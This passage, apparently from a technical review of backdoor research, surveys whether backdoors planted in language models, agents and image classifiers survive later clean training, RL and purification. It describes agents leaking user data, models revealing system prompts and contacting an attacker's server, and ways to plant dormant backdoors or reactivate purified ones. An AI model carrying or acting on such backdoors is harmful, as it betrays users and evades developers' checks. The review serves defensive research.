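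The increase from 6% to 12% in the largest model is a change from six successes to twelve on 100 prompts. With a sample that size, a measured rate of 6% is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 12%, and a measured rate of 12% with one from about 7% to 20%. If RL had no effect, two separate samples of 100 would still differ by six or more successes about one time in seven. The researchers used the same prompts both times, which could make the comparison more precise, depending on how many prompts changed in each direction. Six new successes with no losses would be fairly hard to attribute to chance, whereas nine new successes and three losses would not, although the totals would be the same. This was also one of only two increases of more than two percentage points among the twelve comparisons that Zhan and colleagues made, which included versions of the backdoor that they had deliberately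 made more durable. They leave open whether the increases would happen again.

An earlier version of the experiment, in which the tasks for planting, testing and SFT partly overlapped, gives better evidence that RL can sometimes strengthen a backdoor. The 7-billion-parameter model's ASR rose from 51% to 70% during RL when the trigger came early, but only from about 40% to 44% when it came at a random point. The choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the larger rise, though a peculiarity of one training run could.

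The earlier version also shows that the results of SFT depend heavily on how the researchers divided their data. The smallest model kept an ASR of 49% after SFT, compared with 8% when the tasks were separate, and the middle model kept 40% instead of 20%. Very few complete examples appeared in more than one set, so the models can't have relied much on exact repeats.

The results for the largest model, which has 30 billion parameters, are weak evidence about how well an undamaged model of that size would retain a backdoor. The model solved 33.7% of a standard set of 300 programming problems before the backdoor was planted and 6.7% afterwards, and clean training never restored its ability.

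Boisvert and colleagues found much less erosion. They took customer-service agents trained on a dataset in which half the examples were poisoned, then trained them on up to 5,000 clean examples. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 90%. They also trained web-browsing agents on a dataset that was one-quarter poisoned, then on a version of it with all the poison removed. The ASR was still 100%, even though the clean examples covered the same kind of work in which the agents had learned to misbehave.

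They also tried RL, starting with an agent whose SFT data was 5% poisoned. After three passes through 200 clean tasks, its success on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while its attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on whether the agent completed the task, so an agent that leaked a customer's details and then completed the task would still have received full reward. The training tasks also lacked the trigger, so the leak did not come up in training.

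Training on an unrelated task can weaken a backdoor without removing it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that made it reveal its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Fine-tuning the model to sort news articles by topic reduced the attack success rate to about 40%. The model sorted articles almost as accurately as one with no backdoor (91.55% compared with 91.68%), so its accuracy would have given the developer no reason to suspect a backdoor.

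### When the hidden behaviour earns reward

RL barely affected the backdoors in those agents, but it can greatly strengthen a backdoor if the hidden behaviour helps the model score well. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used SFT to give Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's small commercial model Claude Haiku 4.5 a slight tendency to send the user's question to an outside server and use the answer it returned. After SFT, the models contacted the server in at most 0.2% of attempts. After RL on clean data, they did so in 40–98% of attempts at the kinds of questions used in training, and in 13–30% of attempts at questions from other datasets.

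The behaviour spread because of how the RL algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), assigns credit. The model makes several attempts at each question, and a program scores them. GRPO then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The attacker's server returned correct answers, so an attempt that used it usually beat the model's own attempts at the same question. Each time it did, GRPO made contacting the server a little more likely. The model then used the server more often and was rewarded for it more often, until the behaviour became dominant. Lai and colleagues confirmed that attempts using the server had a higher average advantage (the amount by which a score beats the group's average) before the behaviour became common.

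The change was sudden. Qwen3-8B never contacted the server during the first 144 steps of RL, but by step 300 it did so in nearly every attempt. At 64 attempts per step, those first 144 steps included more than 9,000 attempts. A behaviour with a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing in each attempt would be expected about once in that many, and GRPO can't reward a behaviour until it appears. Rarity may also explain why a weaker version of the planted behaviour, from SFT data with a lower poisoning rate, never grew during 600 steps of the same training.

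The models in these experiments needed no trigger, so the behaviour was not strictly a backdoor. Lai and colleagues then repeated the training with a trigger, a phrase common in the questions used for RL. On questions from other datasets, Qwen3-8B's attack success rate rose from about 1% to 30%, and the model never contacted the server without the trigger. Haiku's rate reached about 73%, with a false-trigger rate of around 7%. RL therefore strengthened the backdoor while leaving it mostly dependent on the trigger, even though neither the RL data nor the reward had been tampered with.

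The conditions favoured the attacker. The models had internet access during RL, and the server had the correct answer to every question in both training and testing. The trigger also had to appear in the RL data, because otherwise there would have been no backdoor behaviour to reward. Lai and colleagues expect RL to suppress a behaviour that lowers the score and to preserve one that doesn't affect it. They tested neither prediction, but the second is consistent with the results of Boisvert and colleagues, whose agents leaked data without any effect on their performance.

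They also argue that it doesn't matter whether a backdoor comes from pretraining or SFT, because the effect depends only on the model's behaviour when RL begins. That is plausible for this mechanism, since GRPO updates depend on the model's outputs, regardless of the stage at which it learned to produce them. Testing this on a model poisoned in pretraining would still be worthwhile, because RL can strengthen the behaviour only if it already appears at least occasionally and in the right format.

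Another experiment shows a limit on what RL can instil. The researchers had the server add an advertisement for a brand of 3D printer to its answers, with an instruction to copy it. Qwen3-8B copied it, and the share of its printer recommendations that mentioned the brand rose from 7% to 68%, even on questions the server never saw. Haiku refused to copy the advertisement because its safety training had taught it to resist that kind of manipulation. But it kept sending users' questions to the server, since doing so did not resemble anything it had learned to refuse.

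### Behaviour that fine-tuning switches on

An attacker who controls a model's weights, and not just some of its training data, can make a hidden behaviour appear only after later fine-tuning. To do this, the attacker simulates the fine-tuning that a future user might do and adjusts the weights accordingly. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, did this with language models of up to 3 billion parameters. One model inserted a brand name into 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning and 65.3% after fine-tuning on ordinary mathematics problems. In most of their experiments, the fine-tuned model showed the behaviour on ordinary inputs, without a separate trigger.

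The same model inserted the brand name into only 0.6% of its answers after training on a general set of questions and answers, which conflicted with the behaviour by teaching the model to respond without advertising. The method is also sensitive to the learning rate, which makes it less robust than the researchers say. After training on medical questions with common settings, another model inserted the brand name into 43.6% of its answers, but this fell to 0.6% when the learning rate was twice as high and 3.2% when it was a tenth as high.

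Image models can carry true backdoors of this kind. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues prepared image classifiers whose trigger worked less than 1% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99% afterwards. This held on five image datasets not used in the preparation. Ordinary backdoors generally weakened under the same fine-tuning, and the success rate of one fell from 91% to 4%. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), also on image models, notes that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken or erase a backdoor by overwriting what the model learned about the trigger.

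These results mean that a developer who tests a downloaded model and finds no backdoor should test it again after fine-tuning. They don't explain why a backdoor from a poisoned corpus survives, because someone who posts text on the web can't fine-tune the model's weights against simulated later training.

### Clean preference training that stopped a backdoor

The clearest contrary evidence comes from Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. During SFT, they planted a jailbreak backdoor like the one Zhang and colleagues had tried in pretraining. The models were Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The SFT data included 4,500 refusal examples, and poisoning 90 of them (2%) was enough for an attack success rate above 90%.

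The researchers then trained the models on clean preference data, in which people had chosen the less harmful of two responses. Some models received DPO, and others received proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of RL that here used a reward model trained on the same kind of choices. Both methods brought the ASR close to zero in every model. Poisoning more of the refusals did not help the attacker. In the smallest model, the ASR after clean DPO was zero even when the researchers had poisoned 4% of them.

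Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training deactivated the backdoor without eliminating it. Their main evidence is that poisoning both the SFT data and the preference data works better than poisoning only one. For the smallest model, poisoning 1.5% of the DPO data alone gave an attack success rate of 92.8%. Splitting the same total between the stages, with 0.5% in SFT and 1% in DPO, gave a rate of 100% and reached it faster. The difference was much greater with PPO. Poisoning the preference data alone achieved almost nothing in both the smaller and larger tests, but it worked in the bigger models if the SFT data was poisoned too.

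These comparisons show that poisoning SFT can make later poisoning more effective. They are weaker evidence that clean training leaves a backdoor behind, because the models never went through a clean preference stage. The first backdoor was still working when the researchers added more poison, so the second poisoning may have maintained it instead of reviving it. In a better test, the researchers poisoned SFT, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not come back. Clean DPO may therefore have weakened it more permanently than the word "deactivated" implies, though failing to revive it with one method doesn't prove that nothing was left.

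DPO had almost no effect on Hu and colleagues' agents, but the preference data had little to do with the hidden behaviour. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiment, every preference pair was directly related to the backdoor's purpose.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in several ways, so no single comparison can show why their results disagree. Together, though, they make some explanations more likely than others.

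| Study | Hidden behaviour | Later clean training | What happened to the ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Leaking user data | SFT on similar or identical kinds of task | Stayed above 90% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Leaking user data | RL, rewarded for completing tasks | 99.7% to 99.6% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | Uploading passwords and keys | SFT on coding tasks | 100% to 20% |
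| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | Uploading passwords and keys | RL, rewarded for solving coding tasks | 20% to 20% |
| *MetaBackdoor* | Revealing the system prompt | SFT on sorting news articles | Fell to about 40% |
| Lai and colleagues | Using an outside server | RL in which the server's answers earned reward | At most 0.2% to 40–98% |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests | DPO or PPO towards harmless answers | Above 90% to near zero |

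The gap between the two sets of agents is probably due in part to how strongly the backdoors were planted. Both sets began with an ASR at or near 100%, but ASR can't distinguish between backdoors that almost always work. Suppose one model gives the hidden response with a probability of 99%, and another with a probability of 99.9999%. A test on 100 prompts would hardly separate them. But in log-odds, which are closer to how a model's internal scores work, the second is three times as far from an even chance, so training would have to move it much further before the behaviour stopped. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned half of the customer-service examples, which could well have produced a backdoor as strong as the second. The gradient analysis by Zhan and colleagues also links a stronger initial backdoor to better survival.

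Strength can't be the whole explanation, because clean DPO defeated the jailbreak backdoor at every dose that Sanderson and colleagues tried. Their experiment differs in that the later data dealt with the hidden behaviour itself, as did the training that stopped Souly and colleagues' Pythia model from switching languages, and perhaps the safety training that removed Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak attack. The web-browsing agents, by contrast, kept leaking data after training on clean examples of the same tasks in which they had learned to leak it. Those examples showed how to browse the web properly when the trigger was absent, which the agents already did.

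Huang and colleagues planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B, then trained the model on a second one with its own trigger and behaviour. In about 56% of 115 experiments, the first backdoor disappeared. In the others, it survived wholly or partly, or its trigger began to set off the second behaviour. When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages, the first backdoor never survived intact. Later training seems to damage a backdoor more when it resembles the original association, even if it doesn't include the original trigger.

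*Sleeper Agents* doesn't fit this explanation well. Rewards for harmless answers should discourage insecure code, and adversarial training targets bad behaviour directly, but the backdoors could survive both. Data that opposes the hidden behaviour may therefore help but not be enough. Refusal is a simple, general response, so a model that learns to refuse harmful requests more firmly may do so whether or not a trigger follows. There may be no equally simple way for a model to avoid writing insecure code.

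In the coding experiment, training for longer on the same data did little to weaken the backdoor. The original 3,000 updates already amounted to nearly five passes through the 5,000 examples. When Zhan and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model another 3,100 updates on those examples, its ASR fell only from 20% to 17%. They then continued from near the end of that run with 4,871 examples that the model had not seen before, and after another 3,100 updates the ASR was 2%. Continuing with the old data instead, for only 800 updates, left it at 16%. A model that has nearly memorized its training examples makes few errors on them, so further training on them changes its weights little, and new examples may change them more. This is a likely explanation for the drop, but it is not established, because the new examples were also failed attempts at coding tasks, whereas the old ones were successes.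 The researchers also did not check whether the model could still perform its task.

The effect of RL on a backdoor seems to depend mostly on the reward. When the hidden behaviour did not affect the reward, the ASR usually barely changed, both for Hu and colleagues' backdoors from pretraining and for those planted after pretraining. When the behaviour raised the reward, RL made it common where it had been rare. When the reward favoured refusing harmful requests, the jailbreak backdoor stopped working. Pretrained and planted backdoors responded similarly in the first case, which gives some reason to expect the same in the other two, but nobody has yet run RL on a model poisoned in pretraining whose hidden behaviour raises the reward.

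## Tests of whether a purified model still holds its backdoor

Clean training brought the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero in several of these experiments, but a low ASR doesn't show whether training removed the backdoor or only suppressed it. Researchers usually check this with a relearning test. They briefly retrain the purified model on a few triggered examples paired with the attacker's answer, then do the same to a model that never had the backdoor. If the purified model responds to the trigger again and the clean model still ignores it, the purified model must have started with some advantage, most likely a leftover part of the backdoor.

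The test requires retraining on enough triggered examples to reveal a backdoor that a model mostly kept, but not so many that a clean model would learn it from scratch. Min and colleagues, who turned an existing retraining method into a systematic test of purification, used five pictures with a small patch because they found that ten would noticeably raise the attack success rate of a clean image classifier.

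### Retraining purified image classifiers

Min and colleagues tested five purification methods. Adversarial neuron pruning deletes neurons that seem sensitive to the backdoor. I-BAU fine-tunes the model while searching for patterns that fool it, and FT-SAM fine-tunes it towards weights that still work after small changes. Feature shift tuning pushes the final layer's weights away from their old values. BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and retrains the model to answer correctly when the trigger is present.

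The researchers then retrained each purified model on 1,000 pictures for five passes. Between one and ten of the pictures carried the trigger, depending on the attack, and the rest were ordinary pictures that kept the model accurate. The table shows the results for ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 5% of its original training pictures poisoned. The first column of figures shows the average ASR across all four attacks before retraining, and the others show the ASR afterwards.

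| Model | Before retraining | Patch (5 pictures) | Noise overlay (1 picture) | Pattern unique to each picture (10 pictures) | Poison with correct labels (2 pictures) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.5% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
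| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |

One picture with the noise overlay, shown five times among a thousand, raised the ASR of the model purified by feature shift tuning from 0.8% to 99.9%, but raised a clean model's ASR only from 0.9% to 8.1%. Pruning and feature shift tuning were among the best methods available by the usual measure, yet the ASR of purified models recovered to an average of about 82% for pruning and 85% for feature shift tuning across the researchers' main settings, which also included two larger networks (ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161) and two other sets of pictures.

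Some recoveries were much weaker than the averages. In ResNet-50, I-BAU's ASR for the patch rose only to 17.9%, compared with 4.1% for a clean model. In DenseNet-161, FT-SAM's ASR for the attack with correct labels reached 12.2%, compared with 4.4%. One model, poisoned at 1% with the noise overlay and then pruned, showed no sign of relearning. Its ASR went from 0.3% to 0.8%, while a clean model's rose to 2.8%. Pruning may have removed that backdoor completely, or a single picture may have been too little to reveal what was left.

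The backdoor generally recovered less when less of the original training data was poisoned. For both the patch and the picture-specific pattern, all five purified models regained less of the backdoor when the original poisoning rate was 1% than when it was 5%. With the picture-specific pattern, BTI-DBF's ASR after retraining was 93.8% at a poisoning rate of 10%, 68.6% at 5% and 36.8% at 1%. Part of the reason may be that this backdoor was weaker to begin with at 1%, where its ASR before purification was 80%. The trend matters for language models because their pretraining data would contain far less poison than any of these image sets, but it would be rash to assume that it continues below 1%. Min and colleagues did not test lower rates because most purification methods have trouble removing the backdoor when the rate is very low, so there would often have been no purified model to retrain.

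### What fast relearning proves

Comparison with the clean model shows that the retraining examples didn't teach the backdoor from scratch, at least for the patch, where the difference was between 0.2% and 100%. But a model descended from a backdoored one shares most of its weights, and that alone might make it relearn quickly. Exact purification is the control for this. It started from the same backdoored model and fine-tuned it for 20 passes, as many as I-BAU and FT-SAM used, but one-tenth of its pictures carried the real trigger with correct labels. The resulting model relearned no faster than a clean one, so a shared origin and a similar amount of fine-tuning aren't enough to explain fast relearning.

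Exact purification is an imperfect control, though, because it also trains the model to give the right answer when the trigger is present. An exactly purified model might resist retraining because nothing of the backdoor remains, or because retraining must first overcome this learned response. Either explanation fits the averages in the table, where the exactly purified models had an ASR of 2.2% after retraining, slightly below the clean models' 2.7%.

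General similarity to the backdoored model could still contribute to fast relearning. Min and colleagues attribute fast relearning to purified weights that stay too close to the backdoored weights along the line connecting them. That explanation doesn't involve a stored trigger feature, but it is compatible with one, since the weights that detect the trigger might be among those that hardly moved. The relearning test can't show which weights are responsible.

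A better control would be to train the purified model on a new trigger and compare how quickly it learns that one and relearns the old one. Backdoor training may leave a model unusually quick to connect any small, consistent pattern with a fixed answer. If so, the model would learn the new trigger almost as quickly as the old one, and fast relearning would be weak evidence that it had retained the original backdoor. Min and colleagues compared purified models with clean and exactly purified ones, but they did not compare old triggers with new ones.

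The comparison would need four measurements, which Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, arranged in a way that could be adapted to relearning. They ran clean and poisoned language models on inputs with and without the trigger and recorded the margin, which is the model's score for the attacker's answer minus its score for the original one. Let g(P,T) be the margin for the poisoned model with the trigger, g(P,0) the margin for the same model without it, and g(C,T) and g(C,0) the margins for the clean model. The effect that needs both the poisoned weights and the trigger is

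I = [g(P,T) − g(P,0)] − [g(C,T) − g(C,0)].

For one backdoor in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the total shift in the margin was 18.7. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5 and the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing, so the remaining 18.2 came from the combination of the two. Zeng and colleagues applied this subtraction to backdoored models, not purified ones, but it would also work for the ASR after retraining. Purified models would replace the poisoned ones, old triggers would replace the triggered inputs, and new triggers would replace the ordinary inputs.

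Suppose a purified model reached 90% on its old trigger and 85% on a new one after the same retraining, while a clean model reached 5% on both. The difference of differences would be only five points, so most of the fast relearning would come from a general readiness to learn triggers. If the purified model instead reached only 5% on the new trigger, the difference would be 85 points, strong evidence that something specific to the old trigger had survived.

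Retraining a purified model to give a new answer to the old trigger would help to identify what remains of the backdoor. A backdoor has to detect the trigger and connect it to a response, and purification might break the connection but leave the detector. A model with an intact detector should quickly learn to give any answer when the trigger appears, not just the old one. There is a hint of this in the agents that Huang and colleagues trained on two backdoors in succession, since the first trigger sometimes began to set off the second behaviour.

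Another useful control would be to purify a clean model and then retrain it. Pruning and resetting layers change a network even if it contains no backdoor, and they could make it easier to train. The clean models in the experiment had not been purified, so the published comparison can't separate the effects of the old backdoor from any side effects of purification. Side effects are unlikely to explain a rise to 100% for all five methods, which work quite differently, but they could explain some of the smaller recoveries.

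The controls are fairly strong evidence that purifying these classifiers usually left behind something that made the old backdoor much easier to restore, while exact purification usually did not. Whether to call what remained a backdoor feature depends on experiments with new triggers and new answers.

### Altered inputs

Retraining requires access to a model's weights, which an outside attacker usually doesn't have. Min and colleagues therefore tested slightly altered inputs, and found that these could bring back the hidden behaviour in a purified model without any change to its weights. On CIFAR-10, altering pictures that contained the trigger raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 66 percentage points on average. The same alterations had little effect on pictures without the trigger. Alterations designed for one purification method also worked to some extent on models purified by other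 methods, with an average ASR of 32.1%.

This result is harder to interpret than the relearning test because even image classifiers without a backdoor are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a model give a wrong answer. The first version of the alterations also fooled clean models. Min and colleagues then penalized any alteration that fooled an exactly purified model, after which the alterations had little effect on clean models.

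The penalty makes the result more convincing, but it also builds part of the conclusion into the method. A search for alterations that fool one model but not another may succeed even when the models differ for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. The clean model still provides some control, because it was a separate check and the penalty used the exactly purified model. A stricter check would run the same search on two clean models. If it often succeeded, the 66-point rise would be much weaker evidence that the backdoor survived. The test also isn't independent of the relearning test, because it used purified models that had already relearned the backdoor as a guide. In some additional experiments, the researchers left out purification methods whose ASR had stayed low after retraining, so they didn't test altered inputs on the models most likely to be free of their backdoors.

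*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) has the most useful figures on this problem because it also tests its method on clean models. The researchers altered the trigger in the same way for every picture. In one version, they could read the purified model's weights but not change them, and in another they could only send it pictures and see its scores. The table gives the ASR for ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over seven attacks. SAU is a purification method based on adversarial training.

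| Model | Original trigger | Altered trigger, weights visible | Altered trigger, scores only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never backdoored | – | 85.0% | 57.0% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| Feature shift tuning | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |

The results for clean models, in the table's first row, make the table much weaker evidence that purification failed everywhere. Altered triggers fooled clean models 85% of the time, about as often as they fooled models purified by I-BAU. When the researchers could see only the scores, altered triggers worked slightly less often on models purified by feature shift tuning than on clean models, and much less often on models purified by SAU. Only models purified by FT-SAM were clearly more vulnerable than clean models in both versions of the test.

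The researchers conclude that purified models are more fragile than clean ones because altered triggers worked on an average of 79.3% of inputs to purified models and 61.7% of inputs to clean ones, across four combinations of network and dataset. The difference was larger on Tiny ImageNet, a harder image dataset with 200 categories, where the figures were 71.0% and 39.8%. But these averages include two methods that often hadn't purified the model. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse left four of the seven backdoors working exactly as before. Such models are bound to be vulnerable, so their results aren't evidence about suppression. For the four methods in the table, the average was 92.2% with the weights visible, seven points above the clean models, and 58.5% with scores only, less than two points above them.

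A reactivating input is evidence of a surviving backdoor only to the extent that it works more often on a purified model than on a clean one, after the same effort to find it. By that standard, the evidence for surviving backdoors is moderate on some datasets and slight on CIFAR-10. Whether an input exploits a surviving backdoor or would also fool a clean model may not matter much for security, since a user is harmed either way. But it matters for explaining persistence, because an input that fools any classifier isn't evidence of anything the model learned from poisoned data.

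### The backdoor existence coefficient

The same study tried to measure surviving backdoors directly, without bringing back the behaviour. Its backdoor existence coefficient compares the activations of the backdoored model, the purified version and a clean model on triggered pictures. The researchers first find the neurons in the backdoored model whose activity changes most when the trigger appears. For each layer, they then use a standard similarity measure called centred kernel alignment to compare those neurons' activity in the backdoored model with that in the purified model, and separately with that in the clean model.

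Let S(D) be the purified model's similarity to the backdoored one in a given layer, and S(C) the clean model's. The similarity of the backdoored model to itself is 1, so the layer's score is

[S(D) − S(C)] / [1 − S(C)].

The coefficient is the average of this score over all layers. If S(C) were 0.4 and S(D) were 0.85, for example, a layer would score 0.45/0.6, or 0.75. The formula fixes the coefficient at 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean model.

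Before purification, the value is 1 by definition. The study plots the values after purification and describes them as still high even where the ASR had fallen almost to zero. They were relatively low for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU, and notably high for feature shift tuning. The researchers suggest that the first three methods resemble adversarial training, whereas feature shift tuning mainly interrupts the path to the output by resetting the final layers. This fits the idea of suppression well, since the earlier layers could keep responding to the trigger after losing their influence on the output.

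The coefficient's zero point is a clean model that was trained separately, whereas a purified model is a modified copy of the backdoored model. Models with a shared history usually have more similar activations than models trained separately, with or without a backdoor. A positive coefficient could therefore partly measure this shared history. Concentrating on neurons that respond to the trigger reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because those neurons also respond to ordinary features of the pictures. An exactly purified model would make a better zero point, because it also descends from the backdoored model. Another check would be to calculate the coefficient for neurons that don't respond to the trigger. If the result were about as high, the coefficient would mostly be measuring general similarity.

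All of the purified models descend from backdoored ones, so ancestry can't easily explain why the coefficient differs between purification methods. The researchers also found that, for most attacks, models with a higher coefficient were easier to fool with an altered trigger. That supports the measure, though each correlation involved only six purification methods, and the cases where Neural Cleanse failed may have strengthened it. A model that purification barely changed has a coefficient near 1 and an attack success rate near 100%, so a few such cases can produce a strong correlation. Among the successful methods, the pattern is less clear. FT-SAM had a relatively low coefficient and feature shift tuning a high one, but when the researchers could see the weights, altered triggers worked on 96.0% of inputs for FT-SAM and 96.5% for feature shift tuning.

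### From image classifiers to language models

Min and colleagues tested only image classifiers and left language models to future work. The other study also tested CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. After further training on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned, CLIP had an average attack success rate of 92.6%. A purification method called CleanCLIP reduced this to 26.8%, but altering the trigger raised it to 80.5%. The published comparison with clean models covers only the ordinary classifiers, so it's unclear how much of that increase depended on the backdoor.

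Before looking for a dormant backdoor in a purified language model, researchers need to check whether the trigger still works but has a different effect. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain how this can happen in text classifiers. One common method, gradient ascent, trains the model to avoid the attacker's answer. If p_k is the probability the model gives to category k, each step lowers the score of the attacker's category in proportion to 1 − p_k for that category, and raises the score of every other category in proportion to its own p_k. The most probable of the other categories therefore gets the biggest increase, whether or not it is correct.

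A trigger might make a news classifier label every article as sport. After gradient ascent, the same trigger might make it label every article as business instead. The attack success rate (ASR) would be zero, because it counts only articles wrongly labelled as sport, but the trigger would still control the output. Chapagain and colleagues therefore also measure accuracy on triggered inputs and how much the trigger changes the model's predictions. These checks need no retraining and would detect a redirected backdoor, but they would miss one that remained in the model without affecting its output.

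The closest equivalent to Min and colleagues' experiment in a large language system is a relearning test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that captions pictures and answers questions about them. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that made the model produce a fixed phrase when a picture contained the trigger. They purified the model in three ways, then retrained each version on between 10 and 500 poisoned examples. The models purified by two older pruning methods returned to a high attack success rate with only 50 examples. The model purified by the researchers' own method, which deletes a few directions from the weight changes made during fine-tuning, regained its backdoor much more slowly.

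The quick recovery after Fine-Pruning is informative because that method had reduced the ASR to 0.6% for one trigger and 3.7% for the other before retraining began. CLP, the other pruning method, does not give a real test of suppression. It had left the same two rates at 59.8% and 50.6%, so the backdoor was still working at that point.

The experiment did not include a model that had never had a backdoor. This is a serious gap because a clean LLaVA might also have learned the backdoor from 50 examples, many more than the one to ten that Min and colleagues used on small pictures. The model purified by deleting directions partly fills the gap, since it came from the same original model and was retrained on the same 50 examples, but its backdoor didn't return as quickly. The examples alone therefore can't explain the fast recovery after Fine-Pruning, unless deleting those directions also made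 the model slower to learn in general. Retraining both models on an unrelated trigger would show whether it did.

Yang and colleagues also measured what purification left in the weights. They compared the weight changes from poisoned fine-tuning with those from clean fine-tuning, and found a few directions that appeared only in the poisoned version. Deleting these directions reduced the ASR to zero for all six attacks they tried on LLaVA, which is good evidence that the backdoors depended on them. They then measured what fraction of the squared size of the weight changes along these directions remained after purification. This fraction was at least 0.93 for every older method, even where the ASR had fallen below 1%, and at most 0.17 for their own method.

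This ratio is a more direct sign of suppression than the backdoor existence coefficient, because deleting the directions shows that they matter to the behaviour. It is less useful for ranking purification methods. The researchers' own method deletes those same directions, so it will almost certainly get a low ratio. Another method could leave them intact, permanently disable the backdoor elsewhere in the network, and still get a high ratio. The relearning results make permanent disabling less likely for Fine-Pruning but don't settle the question for the other methods.

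The LLaVA results are also limited evidence about language models. In the main experiments, fine-tuning changed only the adapter, a small network that converts the image encoder's output into a form the language model can use. The language model stayed fixed, and the triggers were in the pictures, so the backdoor was in the adapter rather than in the language model's weights. It also came from fine-tuning on 3,000 examples, usually with 10% of them poisoned, which is much closer to the image experiments than to a few poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus.

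Huang and colleagues provide evidence from a language model's own weights, but they did not run a relearning test. They planted a second backdoor in Qwen3-8B, then trained the model to behave normally when the second trigger appeared. This training also stopped almost all of the original backdoors that had survived until then. They then translated activations in the middle of the network into the words those activations make more likely. In the example they present, the purified model responded normally to the original trigger, but words connected with that trigger still ranked among the top ten in some intermediate layers.

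The words found in the purified model could be left over from a trigger detector, but they were also prominent in the backdoored model's intermediate layers when the trigger was absent, so their presence alone doesn't show that the purified model recognizes the trigger. Examining the purified model's activations on an ordinary input would help show whether the words are specific to the trigger. Even if they are, only retraining could show whether they make the backdoor easier to restore.

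One earlier experiment on language models was close to a relearning test and had the opposite result. In Sanderson and colleagues' larger models, poisoned PPO was too weak to create a jailbreak backdoor but strong enough to build on an existing one, which is roughly what a relearning test needs. It did not revive the backdoor after clean DPO. This is a reason to doubt that a low ASR in a language model always means the backdoor is only suppressed. However, the DPO had also trained the models to refuse harmful requests, which could make a jailbreak backdoor harder to restore.

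The evidence that purification leaves backdoors behind is therefore strong for image classifiers, suggestive for one vision-language model, and mixed for language models. There seems to be no published relearning test on a language model that learned a backdoor in pretraining and stopped responding to its trigger after post-training. The *Gaperon* models would be suitable for such a test if fine-tuning has stopped either of their triggers from working. Researchers could retrain one copy of the fine-tuned model on a few examples of the original trigger phrase and another on a few examples of a new phrase of the same length. Repeating this with a similar model that was not trained on the poisoned documents would provide the comparison missing from the LLaVA experiment.

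## What the trigger and the safety training change inside the model

Retraining can show that part of a backdoor is still in a model, but not where it is or how it works. To learn that, researchers have to trace what happens inside the model between the trigger and the output. They have done this in detail for one backdoor from pretraining, the French trigger in the *Gaperon* models. Other researchers have studied what fine-tuning changes inside a model, but almost no one has combined the two kinds of study.

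### Three tools

Gaperon-8B has 32 layers. For every token, it maintains a list of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to this list twice. The first addition comes from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The second comes from a small network called an MLP, which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final token into a score for every possible next token, so the trigger can affect the next token only by changing the residual stream at that position.

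Activation patching measures how much each component matters. Kulumba and colleagues ran the model three times on each prompt. In the first run, an English passage ended with the trigger, and the model favoured French. In the second, they replaced the trigger's tokens with random noise, and the model went back to English. The third run was the same as the second, except that they copied in one component's output from the first. If D is the average score of a set of French words minus the average score of a set of English words, then

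recovery = (D with the patch − D with noise) / (D with the trigger − D with noise).

A component with a recovery of 3% brings back 3% of the preference for French.

The third tool, a linear probe, is a simple classifier trained on the residual stream. Kulumba and colleagues trained one for each layer on 30 sentence pairs to distinguish French from English. A probe can show that information is present at some layer, but only an intervention such as patching can show that the model uses it.

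### The circuit behind the French trigger

The trigger takes effect early, in layers 3 to 7, where attention heads gather information from its nine tokens into the last position. The effect is spread over many heads, with no single head recovering more than about 3% of it and the top ten together accounting for 20–25%. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the nine tokens, breaking up the three Latin words, the effect of every head they tested fell to almost nothing. But the trigger usually still works when whole words are reordered. The researchers suggest that the heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the words together. This would explain why the order of the words matters little, since addition gives the same result in any order.

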